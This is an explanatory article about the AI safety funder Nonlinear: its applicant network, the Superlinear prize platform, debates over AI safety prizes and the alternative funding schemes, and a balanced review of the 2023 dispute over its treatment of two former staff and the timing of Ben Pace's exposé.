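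Some people did not trust Nonlinear to run the system. A LessWrong user liked the idea but cited accusations, already circulating, that Nonlinear had mistreated staff. Nonlinear replied that fake accounts might have amplified the accusations, and that it only introduced applicants to funders and did not decide who got money. Another user wanted a tool whose workings anyone could inspect and no one could interfere with, but the announcement offered no such check. This seems a reasonable request, because whoever runs a database can leave an application out or show it to the wrong donors without making any funding decisions.

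### Other ways to reach many funders

Manifund, a non-profit funding platform, gives money to chosen experts, called regrantors, who decide where it goes. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists $5.1 million in 331 grants to 201 projects by mid-2026. It includes the recipient, amount and regrantor for each grant, and often the reasons. Luthien, one of the start-ups in Catalyze Impact's pilot, received $20,000 through regranting in April 2025. The largest recipient in the 2025 budget cycle was Forethought, a research group, which received $365,000 from five regrantors. One of them, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, gave $200,000 and wrote that he had asked Forethought to apply.

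Publishing grants allows the scrutiny that Nonlinear was counting on, because readers can dispute a regrantor's reasons and regrantors can see who else is funding a project. Of the eight projects that received the most in that cycle, seven were funded by at least two regrantors. This is a weaker check than the two-donor rule in the example, because nobody required it and regrantors who read one another's comments are far from independent. But some applicants would rather not discuss their plans or finances in public, and the Network may have suited them better.

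The Survival and Flourishing Fund already had several people judge each application. According to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), an eligible application could go before three separate panels that year, and the fund added up the amounts they recommended. The fund also introduced pledges to match outside donations, one of the ideas Woods had mentioned for later rounds of the Network.

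The Alignment Project, run by Britain's AI Security Institute, pools money as well as applications. Its partners have contributed £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The first round drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries, and the institute has announced 60 grantees. As in the Network, applicants reach many funders with one form, but each application goes through only one selection process, so a project that is wrongly rejected has no second chance within the scheme.

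### Superlinear

Nonlinear also tried paying for results instead of plans. On 2 November 2021, *I'll pay you a $1,000 bounty* (Spartz, 2021) offered $1,000 to anyone whose idea for a bounty related to existential risk found a funder. Spartz would show promising ideas to people with relevant expertise. When a reader asked for forecasts, he gave an 80% chance that at least one idea would be funded by the end of February 2022, and a median of two funded ideas. He hoped to scale up the process a hundredfold, and expected a few bounties of $10,000 to perhaps $1 million and many smaller ones.

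The suggestions covered about the same range. One reader wanted to pay mathematicians like Terence Tao $5 million to spend a year on AI safety. Another proposed small rewards for finding mistakes in important research, like the $2.56 that the computer scientist Donald Knuth paid for each error found in his books. A third preferred grants in most cases, because several people might do the same work for a bounty that only one of them could collect. In the thread, Spartz didn't report how his forecast had turned out, but he wrote in March 2023 that Nonlinear had built a bounty platform and paid out "a few dozen bounties".

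Visitors to that platform, Superlinear, could browse prizes, propose new ones or add money to a prize they liked. In September 2022 it advertised a $500,000 fund, from which it would give ten or more people up to $50,000 each to create their own prizes. Nonlinear reasoned that hundreds of people worked for effective altruism organisations, while thousands more followed the movement and might contribute if offered a reward. A separate contest invited critiques of Holden Karnofsky's Most Important Century essays, which argue that this century may decide humanity's future. Its organisers expected to reward most good-faith entries, which made entering less risky but also made the prize more like a fee for the work.

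Superlinear's most unusual prize was the Truman Prize, with a pool of $100,000. David Manheim, a researcher who also took part in the 2021 thread, came up with it. It offered $5,000 to $10,000 to people who had given up credit for their work to do more good, such as a civil servant who could not be seen to support a controversial idea. Anyone could nominate a candidate. A relevant member of an eight-person committee would choose two other people to help verify the story and decide how much to reveal. The names of these three would always be public, but the winner's name and actions might not be.

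AI Impacts (2022), a research group, distinguishes inducement prizes, which reward whoever achieves a stated goal, from prizes for past achievement, such as the Nobel. The Truman Prize is closer to the Nobel, although its organisers hoped it would also encourage others to put results before recognition. Because of its secrecy, outsiders must trust three people's word that the work was real and valuable. That may be unavoidable for work of this kind, but it makes the prize hard to evaluate.

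It is unclear whether Superlinear is still running. The last public count of its payouts seems to be one Spartz gave in March 2023. Nonlinear announced the Library's closure but does not appear to have announced Superlinear's.

### The case for prizes

Interest in prizes has outlasted the platform's early activity. OscarD's *AI safety prizes* (2026) argues that they work best when nobody can predict who will succeed, when judges can easily verify a solution, and when publicity helps. A funder who can already identify the best team should give it a grant instead. He also sees reasons particular to AI for using prizes, since donors whose investments are growing quickly may do better to pay later, and by then AI systems might help with the judging. There may soon be many such donors. Manifund's *How to spend 100x more on safety* (2025) predicts that billions of dollars' worth of shares in Anthropic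 and OpenAI will become available for safety work.

The main drawback of a prize is that entrants bear the risk. In an early AI Alignment Prize, Zvi Mowshowitz, Vladimir Slepnev and Paul Christiano received over 40 entries and divided $15,000 among six winners. This was excellent value for the organisers, but it came to less than $375 per entry, so entrants who each spent a week would have earned less than $10 an hour on average. People without savings may not be able to enter at all. Competitors also have a reason to hide useful intermediate results, in a field that depends on sharing them. OscarD suggests awarding smaller prizes along the way, on condition that the winners publish what they found.

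If a prize's goal is badly worded, people will meet the stated conditions without doing what the funder wanted. OscarD therefore favours prizes for hardware that verifies how companies use their computing power, because engineers can specify what the device must do. He doubts that anyone could write such a specification for solving alignment, and considers policy work poorly suited to prizes. For interpretability, he cites a $50,000 contest to find the hidden trigger in a model that the organisers had tampered with. By these standards, Superlinear's small bounties were sensible wherever the task was easy to check, but the Truman Prize was a poor fit because its judges had to assess secret work and could often say little about it afterwards.

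Austin Chen, who runs Manifund, commented that people who like prizes overrate large cash awards. In his view, a blog's book review contest had been better at finding talented writers than some very large essay prizes from Open Philanthropy, a major foundation. Organisers also have to seek out potential entrants, make it easy to take part and give quick feedback. Superlinear hoped to list more than 1,000 prizes, and few organisations could do all that for so many. Chen also proposed a yearly "Nobel Prize" for AI safety, with a trusted panel and prestige as the main reward, which might help outsiders see what good work in the field looks like. Another reader, Chris Leong, replied that money can help a new prize gain prestige.

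## The 2023 dispute over Nonlinear's treatment of staff

When the Network opened in April 2023, a LessWrong user was wary of it because of rumours that Nonlinear had mistreated staff. On 7 September, Ben Pace published detailed accusations of mistreatment in *Sharing Information About Nonlinear* (2023). Pace worked for Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, and had started asking questions when Woods and Drew Spartz applied to visit the Lightcone offices he managed. He spent 100 to 200 hours investigating and spoke to 10 to 15 people who had dealt with Nonlinear. His main sources were two former workers, whom he called Alice and Chloe. Both had lived and travelled with Woods and the Spartz brothers, Alice from November 2021 to June 2022 and Chloe from January 2022 until that summer. Pace promised each of them $5,000 of his own money for their time and courage.

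He told readers at the top of the post that much of his material came from a search for negative information, and that he had not tried to give a balanced picture. He suggested that they consider how bad they would expect the results of such a search to be, and change their views only to the extent that his findings differed from that expectation. The advice is sound in principle, but few readers know what six months of looking for complaints would turn up at an ordinary small organisation.

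Nonlinear said within days that it disputed at least 85 claims in the post. It published its full reply on 12 December, with an appendix of about 200 pages of messages, bank records and other evidence. Nonlinear argued that only 2 of the 21 people who had worked for it were complaining, that Pace had taken their word without checking, and that most of the complaints, such as low pay and feeling undervalued, were common in any workplace. Pace had counted about seven workers, while Ozy Brennan, a blogger who read the entire reply and its appendix, could find 12 to 14, many of them unpaid. Brennan thought the right number depended on who counts as an employee.

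### Pay

Both sides agree that Chloe received $1,000 a month in cash and that Nonlinear's founders covered her rent, food and travel. They disagree about the terms and about what the package was worth.

| | Pace's post | Nonlinear's reply | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chloe's cash | $1,000 a month | $1,000 a month | Agreed |
| Chloe's whole package | Supposed to equal about $75,000 a year, which Chloe doubted it did | About $70,000 a year, including about $58,000 in expenses | Disputed |
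| Chloe's terms | A verbal agreement | A written contract and recorded interviews | Disputed, but the records favour Nonlinear |
| Alice's pay | Nothing for five months, about $1,000 a month for two, then about $6,000 on leaving | A stipend and expenses worth about $73,000 a year, then pay she set herself at $72,000 a year | Disputed |
| Timing | Alice had to wait for money | Nonlinear paid her on time | Disputed |

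The figures for Alice may partly describe the same money, since $6,000 is one month's pay at $72,000 a year.

In a comment on Pace's post, Chloe wrote that her complaint was that the founders had been unclear about what counted as pay, and not really about the amount or the contract. For example, she said Spartz had told her that a laptop he bought for her in January meant she had earned more that month, though nobody had said beforehand that it was part of her compensation.

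Nonlinear's own accounts support part of this complaint. Brennan found that Nonlinear was on track to spend $70,000 to $75,000 a year each on Alice and Chloe, as it had said. But about a quarter of the spending on Chloe went on flights, a car, a laptop and a phone that she needed for the job. Employers don't usually count such things as pay, although Nonlinear let her keep the laptop. Without them, a $70,000 package comes to a little over $50,000. The accounts also included the cost of rooms for Alice while she was staying elsewhere, and their columns did not add up.

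Even if the figures are accurate, $58,000 in expenses is worth less to an employee than $58,000 in cash, which she could save or use to move out. Pace's phrase "tiny pay" leaves out most of what the two workers received, but Nonlinear's figure of $70,000 is closer to what it spent on them than to what they earned.

Brennan noticed in Nonlinear's screenshots that Alice's April stipend arrived in mid-June and her May stipend in July. Nonlinear had sent the first on time, but a verification check seems to have held it up. This is evidence of delay, not of refusal to pay, and Pace wrote that Alice did not claim Nonlinear had failed to pay her. Nonlinear said she had told other people that it had not paid her. One LessWrong reader had thought the pay arrangements were probably fraud, but called that allegation "simply false" after reading Nonlinear's reply.

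How much Alice depended on the money remains unresolved. Pace reported that she had €700 in her account when she left. Nonlinear said that, by her own account, she also had a business bringing in about $3,000 a month, which Pace did not mention.

### Living and working with employers

Pace wrote that the non-profit never legally employed either worker. Nonlinear did not claim otherwise, but said that it was not yet incorporated, that this was normal for a start-up, and that it had hired Chloe partly to handle incorporation. Brennan was unconvinced because Spartz already had a charity and another charity was sponsoring Nonlinear, and either could have employed the workers.

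Alice's role was even less clear. According to Pace, Woods had considered her an employee since the end of February 2022, while Spartz saw her as someone who chose to travel and work with them, and her stipend as a gift. Alice believed that she was founding her own organisation with Nonlinear's help. Pace reported that she left after learning that Nonlinear would keep the project's money in its own account. Nonlinear replied that she was managing an internal project with a budget of about $240,000, and that it had said so in writing several times. But it also said that it had given her almost complete control of the budget, and that the project might become independent in about half a year.

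Clara Collier, who edits a magazine sponsored by a larger charity, told Brennan that Nonlinear's messages were consistent with Alice running an incubated organisation. A sponsor normally holds a new organisation's money and handles its accounts until it can manage by itself. Brennan concluded that Alice had good reason to think the project was hers, but did not conclude that it was. Its ownership remains unresolved. A short written agreement, like the contract that the EA Infrastructure Fund required for High Impact Recruitment, could have prevented this uncertainty.

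Pace's claim that the two workers could not live apart from the founders was wrong as worded, because Alice spent weeks in housing run by FTX and a month with her family. He seems to have meant that Nonlinear would not pay for separate accommodation while they travelled together, which Woods did not dispute.

He also reported that the founders advised the two not to spend time with "low value people", including family and locals. Nonlinear denied isolating anyone. It said that the workers could invite friends and relatives, and that when Alice asked how to have more impact, it had suggested spending less time with "random bartenders" and more with leading effective altruists. On average, about seven people were in the house. Brennan thought most of this evidence missed the point, since it showed that the two had plenty of contact with effective altruists, but they may have been complaining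 about losing contact with everyone else.

Both sides agree that Chloe did much of the housework. Nonlinear had hired her as an assistant as well as an operations manager, and although the job advertisement did not mention cleaning, interview transcripts show that she had agreed to it. Nonlinear said that assistant work took about 10% of her time and that she had two paid hours a day to study whatever she liked. The two sides disagree about how the founders treated her. In her comment, Chloe described repacking five suitcases five or six times while Spartz checked her work. She also said that on a day off she had to arrange a trip to another island for seven people and then ring about ten rental companies to find Spartz a quad bike. Nonlinear said that the trip took up one hour of her time on one weekend and that this never happened again. It admitted that Spartz had snapped at her over the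 packing and should have apologised at once.

Chloe's job also involved errands by car, but she could not drive when Nonlinear hired her. Both sides agree that the team taught her and that she drove in Puerto Rico without a licence for a month or two. Pace said she risked jail, but Brennan put the penalty at a $50 fine. Nonlinear said she enjoyed driving and could have taken taxis at its expense. Chloe found taxis hard to get in isolated mountain towns, and had to talk the others into driving her anywhere. Even if nobody meant to pressure her, it is hard to see how she could have done the job without driving.

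### Speaking out

Pace cared most about the accusation that Nonlinear had frightened its former workers into silence. He thought it 85% likely that both of them had good reason to fear retaliation, far more than at any other organisation in the field. Woods had told him that she expected staff and employer not to say bad things about each other. He also published messages Woods had sent Alice after Alice left, which he read as a veiled threat to destroy her career.

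Nonlinear confirmed the gist of the messages. In its paraphrase, Woods told Alice that if the attacks did not stop, Woods would have to defend herself by telling the truth about what Alice had done, which would end Alice's career. Nonlinear considered this a fair warning to someone it said was spreading falsehoods. It added that the two workers had criticised it for a year and a half without suffering the retaliation they feared.

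Both sides agree that Woods gave a warning, but they dispute whether it was a threat. Woods was entitled to answer Alice's stories if they were false, but a message like this from a former employer, in a field as small as AI safety, would also discourage someone from telling a true story. Chloe, whom Woods had described to Pace as "fine", wrote that she too had been terrified of retaliation and had seriously considered leaving AI safety. Brennan considered the question at length and declined to give a verdict.

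### The vegan food

Nonlinear answered one claim almost immediately because it had clear records. Pace had reported Alice's account that she was ill in Puerto Rico in December 2021, that none of the others would leave the house to find her vegan food, and that she therefore "barely ate" for two days. He had printed Nonlinear's denial in the next paragraph.

On the day the post appeared, Nonlinear published messages in which Woods offered to cook Alice vegan food from the house, such as oatmeal or quinoa. Woods then bought mashed potatoes, the only vegan product in the shop that she thought Alice would want. Alice had asked for a burger from Burger King, but the Spartz brothers preferred a restaurant where they could also work. Nonlinear said that Drew brought her a vegan burger the next day. Before he published, Pace had seen the messages about food in the house, but not the ones about the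 mashed potatoes.

The messages changed some readers' minds. One reader had suspected that Woods called Alice unreliable just to dismiss a critic, but now thought Woods might be right, or at least sincere. Others became more sympathetic to Alice. One worked out from the timestamps that she had spent two and a half hours asking for food and had been offered a side salad. Another reader's view barely changed because Pace had already reported that Nonlinear disputed the story.

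Brennan estimates that Alice ate only a light breakfast and the mashed potatoes between dinner on 14 December and dinner on 16 December. "Barely ate" therefore seems accurate, though it is unclear why she did not eat the food in the house. The statement that nobody was willing to go out is false, because Woods did. Alice denied ever receiving the burger, and whether she received it is unresolved.

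Pace also said Alice was working for Nonlinear during the episode, but he later accepted that she had started in about February. Nonlinear said she was just a friend at the time. This slightly oversimplifies the relationship, because Woods wrote on 28 December that Nonlinear was incubating "a promising woman" for a charity not yet chosen, and Pace said this was Alice.

### Should Pace have waited?

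Pace gave Nonlinear less than a week's notice that he would publish. About two and a half days before publication, he held a three-hour call with Woods and the Spartz brothers. They said many of the claims were false and asked for a week to gather evidence, but he refused. Spartz later wrote that the call was "not remotely enough time" and that he had expected it to be the first of many. Spencer Greenberg, whom Nonlinear had named as an adviser when it launched, saw a draft the day before publication and warned of errors, some of which Pace corrected. Two hours before the deadline, Greenberg sent messages contesting another claim, but Lightcone decided it was too late.

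Spartz also warned that if the post was published as it stood, he intended to sue Pace and Lightcone for libel and seek "the maximum damages permitted by law". Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, quoted this publicly as an attempt at intimidation. Spartz replied that Habryka had taken his email "strategically out of context" and posted it in full. In the full email, he stressed that Nonlinear was asking only for a delay until the end of the following week. This changes how the email reads, but he did threaten to sue, and the words "as is" suggest that he might also have sued over an unchanged post published a week later. Nonlinear decided not to sue because it thought a lawsuit would increase "p(doom)", the probability of an AI catastrophe.

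The fullest criticism of Pace's method came in December from TracingWoodgrains, a pseudonymous writer and law student who had not heard of Nonlinear or Pace before. Most of the alleged events had only five witnesses. Pace and his colleagues had listened at length to two of them, then gave the other three a single call after the publication date was set. TracingWoodgrains argued that spending many hours on an investigation does not make it ready to publish, that an author who is still being offered evidence against the story should wait for it, and that someone who repeats an accusation is responsible for it even when attributing it to a source.

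Habryka had defended the decision in September. He argued that sources are especially exposed in the week between warning an organisation and publishing, because they have no public post to point to if someone pressures them. He said a delay would also have taken Lightcone about 40 hours of work, and that most critics would give up if they all had to meet such requests. He had kept quiet about his concerns over FTX before it collapsed, and considered that one of the worst mistakes of his career. He also said Nonlinear could publish any proof it had.

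Habryka and TracingWoodgrains then agreed on a hypothetical version of the case, which TracingWoodgrains put to three journalists without naming anyone. Katie Herzog would have delayed publication. Jesse Singal thought it depended on how quickly the group could produce evidence, and warned against letting the group stall indefinitely. Helen Lewis said she would be very wary of promising sources a publication date. Herzog and Singal employed TracingWoodgrains, but none of the three journalists knew which case it was.

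Pace should probably have waited. Nonlinear published the food messages on the day the post appeared and could have sent him Chloe's contract just as fast. He could have set a final date, accepted evidence for a week and then published whatever he still believed. A commenter suggested publishing both accounts together, which would have avoided the three months when most readers knew only one in detail. Habryka's point about exposed sources is reasonable, but Nonlinear already knew what was coming, so a delay would have extended the risk rather than created it. Still, a week would not have ended the dispute, since the full reply took more than three months and much of it concerns how to interpret events that both sides accept.

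TracingWoodgrains wanted Lightcone to retract the post and apologise, and argued that the faults in the process had destroyed the case against Nonlinear. The faults are a good reason to doubt claims that rest only on Alice's or Chloe's word, but they don't destroy the whole case, because Nonlinear's own documents and statements establish the pay structure, the muddled roles and the warning to Alice.

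Brennan's assessment is the most useful of the three because it relies mainly on what both sides accepted. Brennan considered Pace's mistakes typical of a first-time investigative journalist, and found that Woods's reply often misrepresented Pace and Chloe. For example, it put paraphrases in quotation marks and attributed to Chloe a remark about paperwork that was clearly Pace's. Brennan also strongly objected to the reply's disclosure of private information about Alice. In Brennan's view, Woods and Spartz were not evil or abusive, and the movement should not expel them completely. But Brennan thought they had offered inexperienced people deals that more experienced people would have refused, mixed the roles of employer, friend, mentor and housemate, and shown "astonishingly bad judgment".

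### Consequences

Pace announced on 15 September 2023 that he had finished his investigation. After Nonlinear replied in December, he said he planned to compare its factual claims with his own and correct any errors. In July 2026 the notes at the top of *Sharing Information About Nonlinear* still did not link to such a comparison, so he may never have published one.

Before the post appeared, the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the EA Forum and the movement's main conferences, had stopped inviting Nonlinear to present at those conferences because of the rumours. A former intern had turned down an invitation to work on Superlinear for the same reason. Pace recommended that professional communities exclude Nonlinear if they wanted people to be able to speak about bad experiences at work. Nonlinear said that event organisers had withdrawn invitations and that its reputation had suffered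 badly. It also reported that the EA Forum had banned someone for using fake accounts in an earlier thread of rumours, which gives some support to its suspicion that such accounts had amplified the accusations.

No funder seems to have announced that it would stop funding Nonlinear. The grant totals on the EA Forum's page may be out of date, so they cannot show whether donors withdrew because of Pace's post.

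Nonlinear maintained that the accusations were almost entirely false, misleading or exaggerated, but it changed the arrangements that had led to them. Its staff now work remotely and no longer live with the founders. It no longer pays staff through a mix of a stipend and expenses, and it hires only assistants who have done the job before. Chloe had written in September that she was glad the founders had stopped living with employees, but she thought the problem was more fundamental than that.
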